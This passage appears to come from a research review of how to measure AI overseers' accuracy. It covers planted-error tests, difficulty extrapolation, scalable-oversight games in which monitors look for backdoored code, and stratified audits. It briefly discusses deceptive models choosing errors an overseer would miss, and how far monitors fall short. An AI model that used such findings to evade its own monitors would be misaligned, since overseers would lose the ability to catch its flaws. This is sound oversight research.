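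Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers while catching its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. An overseer can raise its catch rate on planted errors by objecting to almost everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three AI models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one reported them in almost all. Some of the claims the researchers checked were wrong, and others were correct but trivial.

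Researchers can measure false alarms when an overseer looks for natural errors by asking experts to check what it flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for 316 mistakes that an AI system reported in published AI papers. The experts confirmed 83.2% of them, which is the system's precision. The study gives no catch rate because the experts checked only what the system had flagged.

### Making planted errors harder and more natural

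Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tried to plant errors that matter to a paper and are difficult to find. They had AI models extract the main claims of 623 machine learning papers and alter the text to undermine each claim. The error had to be conceptual, fit its surroundings and be detectable from the text alone. The model that wrote the errors then discarded those it judged too easy, tried to find the rest in the altered papers, and discarded those it found. The table shows how many errors remained at each stage:

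| Stage | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Left after removing invalid errors and those judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Left after the model tried to find them | 1,560 | 632 |
| Left in papers that could be turned into readable PDFs | 1,287 | 468 |

The researchers kept one error per paper, which gave 713 test items. People reviewed a sample of 118 and judged 110 to be valid errors. GPT 5, the best of five models, found 39.1% of the planted errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper, and 9% when only its first choice counted.

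This filtering makes the errors harder, but not necessarily more natural, so a 39% catch rate on them could be above or below the rate on real errors. The filter also depends on luck. GPT 5 found none of the errors in its own set during filtering but later found 31% of them, so the set includes errors it only sometimes misses. Because every error had to be detectable from the text alone, the test excludes mistakes that a reader could discover only by repeating an experiment or looking up a source.

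*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) combines natural and artificial errors in a group of expert-checked datasets. The medical set contains errors that AI models made on their own, on questions chosen to trip them up. The errors in the other two sets are artificial, written by experts for science and by AI models for mathematics. The best model correctly identified the error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, 69% of the science ones and 87% of the mathematics ones. The detection rate for natural errors therefore fell between the rates for the two artificial sets, but the subjects differ too much to show whether natural errors are harder to find.

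A coding dataset of arguments about whether a program is correct gives clearer evidence of what such tests can miss. The best model identified the flaw in 77% of the bad arguments, but in only 40% of those that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Human experts scored 26% on the latter, perhaps partly because people disagree about what the flaw is. Many tests identify flawed work by its wrong final answer, so they leave out errors like these.

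Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that adding flaws is always somewhat artificial. They also caution that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of a deceptive model, which would have reason to choose mistakes its overseer would miss.

### When planted errors are still informative

A planted-error test can show that an overseer is inadequate even if nobody knows the mix of errors in real work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and graded them as subtle, clear or blatant. A blatant error might be a set of percentages adding up to more than 100, or an equation whose units made no sense. Two small AI models built for reviewing papers caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors, so they are poor at finding such errors, however common these are in real papers.

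This reasoning requires the planted errors to be genuine and no harder than the real ones. It does not work for FLAWS, whose makers deliberately removed the easy errors. Nor does catching the planted errors show that an overseer would catch the real ones, since it may catch every blatant error and still miss most of the subtle ones.

Planted errors can also help a tester choose between overseers, because a change in difficulty often affects all of them in the same direction. The errors that GPT 5 wrote for FLAWS were harder to find than Gemini's, but the five models ranked in the same order on both sets when allowed ten guesses. Zubeldia and colleagues found essentially the same ranking at each level of severity. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models caught 64%, 44% and 11% of the errors in machine learning papers. A different mix of errors probably wouldn't reverse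 differences that large.

Small differences between systems are less dependable. In the astrophysics papers, a system called Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 by 71% to 61%, helped by a module that retrieves cited papers and checks them. In the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature better, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and Skepthical 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) report in *ProReviewer* that their reviewer caught 27% of a set of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for its strongest rival. That is evidence of an advantage on those errors, but a different mix of errors could reduce or reverse it.

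A planted-error test can also miss differences between systems that matter on real work. Three of the systems that Teo and colleagues tested scored between 6.0% and 6.5% on planted contradictions, but their loose scores on the withdrawn papers ranged from 5% to 18%.

Comparisons are least reliable when one overseer has an advantage that applies only to planted errors. For example, if an AI assistant recognizes the style of AI-written flaws, Leike's trial will exaggerate how much the assistant helps people with real ones. Xi and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by excluding from their overall ranking every result in which a model searched for errors it had planted.

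## Can accuracy on hard items be extrapolated from easier ones?

A tester who has no answers for the hardest items can try to predict the overseer's accuracy on them from its accuracy on easier ones. The tester scores each item's difficulty, measures accuracy at every difficulty level that has enough known answers, fits a curve to the results, and extends the curve to harder levels.

Unlike a planted-error test, extrapolation can use the producer's own mistakes. But the tester has to judge how difficult an item is without knowing its answer, and guess how accuracy changes with difficulty beyond the last measurement.

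### A scale for difficulty

Designers of educational tests place questions and students on a common scale with item response theory. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct response depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))].

Here *θ* is the overseer's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the item it judges. The overseer is right half the time when the two are equal, 88% of the time when its ability is 2 units above the item's difficulty, and 12% of the time when its ability is 2 units below.

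Nobody can observe *θ* or *b* directly, so a computer estimates them together from a large table of right and wrong responses. Items that even able test-takers get wrong receive a high *b*. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six public benchmarks, using more than 4,000 language models' responses to each. The accuracy of newer models, whose responses had not gone into the estimates, also fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest. Difficulty estimated from one group of models can therefore predict which items another model is more likely to get wrong.

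Researchers have begun to apply item response theory to AI judges. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used it to examine whether seven judges stayed consistent when the prompt changed and whether they agreed with people about quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares the items that remain unexpectedly hard for AI judges, after the item response model has been fitted, with those that remain hard for human annotators. Both studies concern items the judges have already rated, but extrapolation requires knowledge of items beyond those.

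Estimating an item's difficulty score, *b*, requires knowing which responses were right, so it can't be done for items without ground truth. For those, the tester has to use a visible proxy for difficulty, such as the item's length, an expert's rating or the time a person would need.

Kordi and colleagues found that visible features are poor guides to how hard a question is for a language model. They measured each feature's rank correlation with difficulty, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, but answer length had a correlation of −0.28 in a set of exam questions. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. These figures are about the difficulty of answering questions, not of judging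 answers.

A tester can also run an AI judge several times on the same item and see how often its verdict changes, but this does not reveal flaws that the judge misses every time.

### Three curves through the same measurements

Even if difficulty is measured perfectly, the data may fit more than one curve. Suppose an overseer's accuracy is 96% at difficulty 1, 92% at difficulty 2 and 85% at difficulty 3. A tester could fit a straight line, a logistic curve that falls toward zero, or a logistic curve that falls toward 50%, the accuracy of random guessing when half the items are correct. The second curve has the same shape as the one-parameter model, except that the tester also adjusts its steepness.

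| Difficulty | Measured | Straight line | Logistic, falling to 0% | Logistic, falling to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 85% | 85.5% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 4 | none | 80% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | none | 75% | 57% | 66% |
| 6 | none | 69% | 39% | 59% |

All three curves fit the measurements to within about a point, but their predictions of the overseer's accuracy at difficulty 6 range from more than two thirds to less than half.

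More data at the easy levels would hardly help tell the two logistic curves apart, because they differ there by less than 0.2 points. At difficulty 4 they are 2.4 points apart, and a tester would need about 5,000 known answers to get a margin of error half that size. At difficulty 6, about 100 known answers would be enough, but the tester doesn't have answers to items that hard.

Random error adds to the uncertainty. If the tester had 200 items at each of the three easy levels and knew that the straight line was right, the prediction of 69% would still have a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points.

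The curve that falls to zero predicts accuracy below chance, but it can't be ruled out for that reason, since the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning. On an even mix of correct and incorrect work, an overseer with 39% accuracy would do worse than a coin toss, and anyone could reach 61% by reversing its verdicts. This is unusual and can happen only if hard items systematically mislead the overseer, so that flawed work looks sound or sound work looks flawed.

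An accuracy below 50% does not always mean that an overseer is doing worse than chance. GPT-4o scored 39% on the hard *OSReward* runs because it accepted most of them and most were failures, but its balanced accuracy there was about 54%, slightly better than guessing. Testers should therefore use balanced accuracy to check whether an overseer has fallen below chance.

The right floor also depends on the overseer's task. If it has to name the faulty step in a long proof, lucky guesses are rare and its success rate can fall close to zero. If it only has to say whether the proof is correct, 50% is a more natural floor, although accuracy can fall below that if the producer has learned to write convincing errors. The measurements at difficulties 1 to 3 do not help the tester choose between these floors, so the tester has to rely on knowledge of how the overseer fails.

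### Experience with task length

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has run into these problems in practice. It measures how well AI agents complete tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time a human expert needs as its difficulty scale. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures and defines the agent's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they study were also getting harder to measure.

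The choice of curve makes a large difference even near the data. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A few failures on very easy tasks make the whole of the usual curve flatter, which raises the predicted success on long tasks.

In a test of an overseer, a few wrong labels on easy items could likewise inflate the accuracy predicted for hard ones. In the example above, suppose about 2% of the labels at difficulty 1 are wrong, so measured accuracy there is 94% instead of 96%. The logistic curve that falls to zero would then predict more than 50% accuracy at difficulty 6, up from 39%.

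Longer tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. METR (2026) pointed out in January that all the tasks in its main collection are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A curve fitted to self-contained tasks doesn't measure performance on collaborative work. Similarly, an overseer's record on ten-page proofs may reveal little about its accuracy on a 200-page proof that depends on a dozen other papers.

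Selection can affect the difficulty scale itself. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), METR sets a task's length to the average time of the people who succeeded at it, and uses a rougher estimate when nobody did. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An uncertain scale may therefore be good enough for tracking a trend but too poor for predicting accuracy on a particular kind of hard item.

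### Predicting oversight from general capability

So far, difficulty has been a property of the task, but errors are also harder to catch when the producer is more skilled. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, extrapolated in that direction. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent:

- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
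- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for hidden harmful behavior in a program.
- In Mafia, a group tries to identify the one hostile player among them.
- In Wargames, a monitor supervises an AI system in a simulated company.

From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

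P(win) = 1 / [1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)].

This is the one-parameter formula in different units, with the opponent's rating replacing the item's difficulty. A gap of 400 points equals about 2.3 units on the earlier scale, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win about 9% of the time.

The researchers then related skill at each game to general capability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They proposed a relation made of three straight pieces. Below some level of capability *g*₁, a model cannot play the game properly, so its rating stays flat at a low value *s*₁. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, the rating rises steadily with capability *g*:

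rating = *s*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁).

Above *g*₂ it is flat again, because there is nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are.

A simple counting game, in which players race to say "21", broadly showed all three pieces. In the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to decide whether to fit a plateau or only a straight line. Such a criterion can find a plateau within the range of the models tested. But if an overseer's skill levels off just above that range, the data contain no sign of it and the fitted line keeps rising.

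The fitted lines differed greatly between games:

| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Opponent's skill as capability rises | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column describes a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, and the chain uses the number of steps that gives the best chance that every check succeeds.

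A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right 50% of the time, so the 51.7% success rate means that the judge would contribute almost nothing. Random players almost never win the other three games, so a 10% success rate in one of them could represent more real oversight than Debate's much higher rate.

All four predictions also go beyond the data. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points above it. The calculation is useful for exploring what would happen if the fitted lines continued without a plateau, but it does not measure oversight at a gap of 400.

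The differences between games are better supported, because the researchers observed them within the range they tested. Even within Debate, the judge's skill rose with capability on three sets of questions but stayed mostly flat on a fourth. A slope measured for one kind of work is therefore not a reliable estimate for another.

### From exam questions to unsolved ones

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly in *UQ* by using AI judges on questions whose answers nobody knew. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept questions that had attracted views and votes for at least two years without an answer, used AI models to filter out unclear and easy ones, and had people select the final 500.

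The researchers wanted an AI judge, which they call a validator, to screen AI-written answers before experts spent time on them. To compare possible validators, they needed questions with known answers, so they used 500 from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions written by experts who supplied the answers. These 500 formed a surrogate set, meaning known-answer items used in place of the items one cares about.

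The final validator has three stages. It first infers what question the answer would fit and compares this with the real question. It then checks facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. Each stage runs three times, and the validator rejects the answer if any run gives a negative verdict.

With OpenAI's model o3 running every stage, the validator judged 82% of the answers in the surrogate set correctly. Only 13% of those answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have scored 87%. The validator accepted 34% of the correct answers and rejected 89% of the wrong ones. The published percentages imply that it accepted 71 answers, of which 22 (31%) were correct.

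The researchers then tried their validators on 30 other Stack Exchange questions and found much the same pattern of accuracy, which they took as evidence that performance transfers. But with only 30 independent verdicts, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The 30 questions also had known answers, such as ones accepted on the site, so the check could not measure the validators' accuracy on questions that nobody has been able to answer.

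Eight AI models then attempted the 500 unsolved questions. The validator accepted 193 of their 4,000 answers, covering 144 questions. By September 2025, experts and some of the original askers had checked 106 of the accepted answers, covering 91 questions. Eleven answers to 10 questions were correct. That is about 10% of the answers checked, compared with 31% on the surrogate set. The wrong answers often cited works that do not exist, which the validator did not detect.

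This drop may have occurred only because correct answers were rarer, so it does not prove that the validator was worse at judging answers to unsolved questions. Suppose only 4% of those answers were correct, and the validator accepted correct answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates as before. Of 1,000 answers, 40 would be correct, and the validator would accept about 14 of them. It would also accept about 109 of the 960 wrong ones, so its precision would be 11%.

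| | Surrogate set | Unsolved questions if the rates were unchanged | Unsolved questions as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 13% | 4% (assumed) | Unknown |
| Share of answers accepted | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Precision | 31% | 11% | About 10% of those checked |

The assumption of 4% is plausible. In a separate exercise, human reviewers checked four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions and found only one of the 100 answers correct. With a sample that small, the true share of correct answers could be as high as about 5%.

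But unchanged rates do not explain why the validator accepted only 5% of the answers. With a catch rate of 89%, it would have accepted 11% even if every answer were wrong. Unless most of the answers were correct, which nobody believes, it must have caught about 95% of the wrong ones, a larger share than on the surrogate set. So if the o3 version is the right comparison, the surrogate set overstated the validator's precision and understated its catch rate.

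Part of the explanation may be which model wrote the answers. The validator accepted 15% of the answers from o3-pro, the strongest producer, and 3.4% of those from the other seven models. If the checked answers are typical, it caught about 86% of o3-pro's wrong answers and 97% of the other models'. The overall catch rate of 95% would then overstate how well the validator catches errors from o3-pro, whose answers people would most want to use.

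The comparison also depends on the version of the validator. The researchers tested a stricter version on the surrogate set, which required both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept an answer. It accepted 25% of correct answers and rejected 94% of wrong ones, with a precision of 40%. If 2.7% of the answers to unsolved questions were correct, a validator with the same acceptance and rejection rates would accept 6% of all answers with a precision of 11%, close to the observed results. On that comparison, the rarity of correct answers explains nearly the whole drop in precision.

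Nie and colleagues also note that the checked answers lean toward wrong ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right. Another 87 accepted answers were still unchecked. The validator's precision would be about 6% if all of them were wrong and 51% if all were right. For precision to have stayed at 31%, 49 of the 87 would have to be correct. That seems unlikely, because only 11 of the first 106 were correct, but it is possible.

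To predict the precision, a tester would have needed the two rates and an estimate of the share of answers that were correct. The surrogate set could not provide that estimate, because its share of correct answers reflected how well AI models do on exam questions. The researchers could have made a better forecast by assuming a range of lower shares, such as 1% to 5%. With the o3 version's rates, the predicted precision would have been between 3% and 14%.

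### Evidence from training

A larger literature studies whether language models that *learn* from easy examples improve on hard ones. The early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and compared them with models trained on hard questions. They measured how much of the possible improvement the easy questions delivered:

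gap recovered = (*E* − *U*) / (*H* − *U*).

*E* is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, *H* is the accuracy on them after training on hard data, and *U* is the accuracy on them with no training data. If *E* were 58%, *H* were 60% and *U* were 50%, training on easy data would have recovered 80% of the gap between *U* and *H*.

Hase and colleagues usually found that training on easier questions recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, for several models and several definitions of "hard". The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test. For college science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

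Kordi and colleagues found less transfer between difficulty levels than earlier work had. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups using their difficulty estimates, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one. They think earlier work overestimated transfer partly because it relied on human ideas of difficulty, so the "hard" questions included many that were easy for a model.

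Both studies found that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap between training and test items grows, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. They also used different models and measures of success. Kordi and colleagues report the improvement over an untrained model, while Hase and colleagues compare that improvement with the one from training on hard data, which can also be small.

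Neither study measured whether a score on easy items predicts a score on hard ones. Good transfer in training does not imply that it would, because a model can benefit fully from easy training data and still be much less accurate on hard items than on easy ones. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, but models were still less accurate on harder questions by every definition of difficulty.

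The training results matter for an overseer that learned from easy, checkable items. If its training transfers only to items of similar difficulty, its accuracy may drop sharply just beyond the hardest items with known answers, where the tester's measurements also stop. A smooth curve fitted to those measurements would miss the drop.

Extrapolation depends heavily on how difficulty is defined. Hase and colleagues found only low correlations among their measures of difficulty, so an item that is much harder than the tested items by one measure may fall well within their range by another. A tester could fit the accuracy curve using several measures and compare the predictions. If the predictions disagree badly, the extrapolation is unreliable, but agreement would not prove it right.

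### Testing the prediction

Every study of transfer from easy to hard items needs answers to the hard ones. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only questions that people had reliably labeled, and that their results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem as a general objection to relying on such transfer. If nobody can score performance on the harder task, nobody can directly measure whether success on an easier task carries over to it.

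The objection applies equally to a tester's curve. A tester can show that the curve predicts accuracy at difficulty 3 from difficulties 1 and 2, but using this as evidence about difficulty 6 assumes that the pattern continues. In the example with three curves, a straight line through the first two levels, 96% and 92%, predicts 88% at the third, which is three points too high. Though small, that error is the first sign of a bend that could take accuracy down to 39%.

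Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: a theory of generalization good enough to predict an overseer's accuracy on hard tasks without scoring them, or better methods for scoring those tasks. Such a theory does not yet exist. It would have to derive the overseer's accuracy from something a tester can check independently, as an engineer can calculate the load a bridge can bear from the properties of steel.

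The reply to the objection is that some hard items are eventually answered. A tester can write down a prediction of the overseer's accuracy on items slightly beyond the known range, wait for the answers, and compare. If the prediction fails, the tester learns that the curve is wrong before relying on it for harder items. In the three-curve example, 500 known answers at difficulty 4 would be enough to distinguish the straight line's prediction of 80% from an actual accuracy of 73%. They would not be enough to distinguish the two logistic curves, but 500 answers at difficulty 5 would be.

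Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for new answers by using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The answers exist, but the model cannot have memorized them. Older and weaker models have earlier cutoffs, so more of this research is available for testing them. These tests would show how an older overseer's accuracy changed as the work got harder, though a newer overseer's accuracy might change differently.

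Work on a related problem shows that measuring the accuracy of extrapolations is practical. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) predicts how well a system performs when it generates many answers and an imperfect checker selects among them. In one experiment, with mathematics and programming problems and a simulated checker, the paper's method used 32 attempts to predict results for up to 8,192. Its predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a standard power-law curve. In another experiment, which used the software repair that the checker scored highest, the power law was off by 1.6 points and the paper's method by 3.3.

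Extrapolation over a long distance can thus be accurate, but the best curve in one setting was not the best in the other, and the researchers knew this only because they had the later results. They extrapolated over the number of attempts on the same kinds of problem, whereas moving to harder problems can change which errors occur as well as how often.

Testing predictions as answers arrive has its own selection problem, because the first answers to arrive are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a tester predicts an overseer's accuracy on 200 open problems, and people settle 40 of them within a year. Those 40 were probably easier to settle than the other 160, so a prediction that holds for them may fail for the rest. The *UQ* study had the opposite bias, because it was easier to confirm that an answer was wrong than that it was right.

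## Does sorting an audit by difficulty remove the bias?

Testers can extrapolate when they have no answers to the hardest items. But they often have a few, and a single average gives those few almost no weight next to thousands of easy ones. In the three-group example, the overseer was right on 95% of routine items, 80% of hard ones and 55% of frontier ones. If the tester takes 1,000 known-answer items without selecting for difficulty, about 839 will be routine, 157 hard and only three or four frontier.

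In a stratified audit, the tester sorts items into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and measures the overseer's accuracy in each one.

### Running a stratified audit

The audit has five steps:

1. Rate the difficulty of every item the overseer has judged, including the items without known answers.
2. Divide the items into strata and record each stratum's share of the work.
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum and obtain ground truth for it.
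4. Calculate the overseer's accuracy in each stratum.
5. Multiply each accuracy by the stratum's share of the work, add the results, and publish the figure for each stratum beside the total.

In the example, the sorted audit gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%, which is the overseer's true average. The unsorted known-answer test gave 92.5%. The sorted audit would also show the 55% accuracy on frontier items separately, which is impossible with a single average.

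These figures are correct only if three conditions hold. First, the tester must be able to rate difficulty without using the answer, because the tester has no answer for most frontier items. Second, every stratum must contain some items whose answers the tester can get. Third, within each stratum, the overseer must be as accurate on the items with answers as on the items without them. Ulichney and Coston point out that testers can partly check the second condition from the data. The third is the missing-at-random assumption again, applied within each stratum.

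*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how well the method works when all three conditions hold. The researchers sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions into strata by the model's stated confidence, checked a small random sample from each stratum, and repeated this 5,000 times. The model was answering questions rather than judging work, but the arithmetic is the same. On average, the estimates almost exactly matched the true accuracy of 80.5%, although stated confidence is often a poor guide to the chance of being right. A bad difficulty rating does not bias the average if the tester samples at random within each stratum and can check every item sampled.

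Sorting made the average only slightly more precise. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points, and it would have been about 2.8 with an unsorted random sample of the same size. The main benefit of a stratified audit is therefore the separate score for each stratum.

The simulation also had an answer key for every question. In the three-group example, a tester who draws 50 frontier items at random can expect to find the answer to only one of them. The tester will be tempted to use whatever frontier items have answers instead, which would make the sample no longer random.

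### Selection within a stratum

The items with answers may be the easiest in their stratum. Suppose only 2% of frontier items can be checked, and the overseer is right on 16 of those 20 items, or 80%, but on only 55% of the whole stratum. The audit will then give a frontier accuracy of 80% and an overall accuracy of 57% + 24% + 8% = 89%, when the true overall accuracy is 86.5%.

| | Overall accuracy | Frontier accuracy |
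|---|---|---|
| Unsorted known-answer test | 92.6% | Not measured separately |
| Stratified audit | 89% | 80% |
| True value | 86.5% | 55% |

Stratifying removes more than half of the error in the average here. It also replaces the 92.6% score that someone might have applied to frontier items with a score of 80%. The new score is closer to the truth but still 25 points too high, and it may do more harm because people will read it as a measurement of the items they were worried about.

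The covariance formula for selection bias also covers this case if the tester applies it to each stratum separately. With *w* for a stratum's share of the work, and *A* and *q* again for accuracy and checkability, the remaining bias in the average is

sum over strata of *w* × Cov(*A*, *q*) / mean(*q*),

where the covariance and the mean cover only the items in that stratum. In the example, the routine and hard strata contribute nothing, and the frontier stratum contributes 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points. Stratifying thus removes the bias that comes from differences between strata and leaves the bias that comes from differences within them.

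Narrower strata limit such differences, but each has fewer known answers. Splitting the frontier stratum into four would leave about five known answers in each part. The split would not help at all if the property that makes an item both hard to check and hard to judge, such as a well-hidden flaw, does not affect the difficulty rating.

### How many answers each stratum needs

Even a representative sample may be too small to be of much use. An overseer with error rate *e* has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of getting *n* random items all right. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 items without an error, because an overseer with a 5% error rate would have only a 0.95^59, or about 0.049, chance of getting them all right. If the overseer makes one error, the tester needs 93 items. Showing that the error rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 items without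 an error.

The frontier stratum in the example has only 20 known answers. Even if the overseer got all 20 right, its error rate could be as high as 14%. An unsorted test of 1,000 items might include four frontier items, and a perfect score on those four would be compatible with an error rate of up to 53%. If 2% of frontier items are checkable, the tester would need about 2,950 of them to collect 59 known answers, which means drawing from about 29,500 items of ordinary work.

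Even an overseer that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of judging all 59 items correctly, so a tester who wants to avoid rejecting good overseers needs to use a larger sample and allow some mistakes.

Showing that an overseer is bad takes far fewer items. If the overseer errs on 45% of frontier items, a random sample of four will include at least one mistake 91% of the time. A small frontier sample can therefore reveal a bad overseer, although selection makes this less likely. If the overseer errs on only 20% of the *checkable* frontier items, the chance of seeing a mistake in a sample of four falls to 59%.

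A tester also has to decide how to divide the audit among the strata. The standard rule is Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise overall average for a given number of checked items. It assigns each stratum a number of items proportional to its share of the work times the standard deviation of the overseer's results there. For right-or-wrong verdicts with accuracy *a*, the standard deviation is √(*a*(1 − *a*)), which is largest when the overseer is right half the time. If some answers cost more than others, the rule becomes

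sample size ∝ share of work × standard deviation / √(cost per answer).

Suppose an answer costs 1 unit for a routine item, 4 for a hard one and 25 for a frontier one:

| Stratum | Share of work | Standard deviation | Cost per answer | Share of audit, equal costs | Share of audit, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 0.218 | 1 | 43.5% | 65.1% |
| Hard | 30% | 0.400 | 4 | 39.9% | 29.9% |
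| Frontier | 10% | 0.497 | 25 | 16.6% | 5.0% |

Only 5% of the audited items are frontier items, though they take up about 40% of the budget. In an audit of 1,000 items, the average would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points, but the frontier score would be based on 50 items and have a margin of about 14 points. The rule works as intended, since it is designed to minimize the error in the average, regardless of the error in any one stratum.

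A tester who cares about accuracy on frontier items should depart from the rule. For the same money, they could check 100 frontier items, 75 hard ones and 298 routine ones. The margin of error on frontier items would shrink from 14 points to about 10, while the margin on the average would grow from 2.2 points to about 3.2. Most people deciding whether to trust an overseer with difficult work would probably accept that trade-off.

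The standard deviations are unknown before the audit, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* suggests estimating them by first checking about ten items in each stratum. The researchers then add half a right result and half a wrong one to each group of ten. Otherwise, a stratum with ten right results would have an estimated standard deviation of zero, and the rule would assign it no more items.

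*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses an AI judge's scores instead of a pilot. If the judge gives an answer a probability *s* of being correct, the answer's variance is taken to be *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. The tester then assigns fewer people to check answers where the judge is confident. This saves effort if the judge's confident scores are usually right. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the rate of human review by stratum can save up to 12.9% of the reviews when the judge predicts human ratings well in one stratum and badly in another. But if the judge is confidently wrong about some answers, those answers will get the least human review even though they need it most.

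### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to find out what incomplete data establish without any assumption about the missing part. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* applies it to audits. Let *p* be the share of a stratum that the tester has checked, *m* the overseer's accuracy on that share, and *u* its unknown accuracy on the rest. The accuracy on the whole stratum is

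*pm* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true figure lies between *pm* and *pm* + 1 − *p*. In the frontier stratum, 2% of verdicts were checked and 80% of those were right, so the limits are 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% and 1.6% + 98% = 99.6%.

This worst-case range covers any possible difference between checked and unchecked items, so it shrinks only when the tester checks a larger share of them. Testing five times as many frontier items while still checking 2% would leave it unchanged. A margin of error, by contrast, accounts for chance in a random draw and shrinks as the sample grows. Sorting doesn't narrow the worst-case range for the overall average, because it adds no answers.

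Assumptions about the unchecked items can narrow it considerably:

| Assumption about unchecked frontier items | Possible frontier accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% to 99.6% |
| Overseer does no better on them than on checked items | 1.6% to 80% |
| The same, and it is right on at least half of them | 50.6% to 80% |
| Its accuracy on them is within 10 points of its accuracy on checked items | 70.2% to 89.8% |
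| Its accuracy on them is the same as on checked items | 80% |

The true value in the example, 55%, fits the first three rows but not the last two. Those two rows use stronger assumptions, which make their results more precise but incorrect in this example.

The assumption in the second row is a form of the selection argument, and it makes the audit's 80% an upper limit. A tester can look for evidence of it by comparing the overseer's accuracy on items whose answers came easily with its accuracy on items that took experts weeks to settle. If the overseer does worse on the second group, it probably does worse still on items that nobody has settled. If it does as well or better on the second group, the tester has little reason to call 80% an upper limit.

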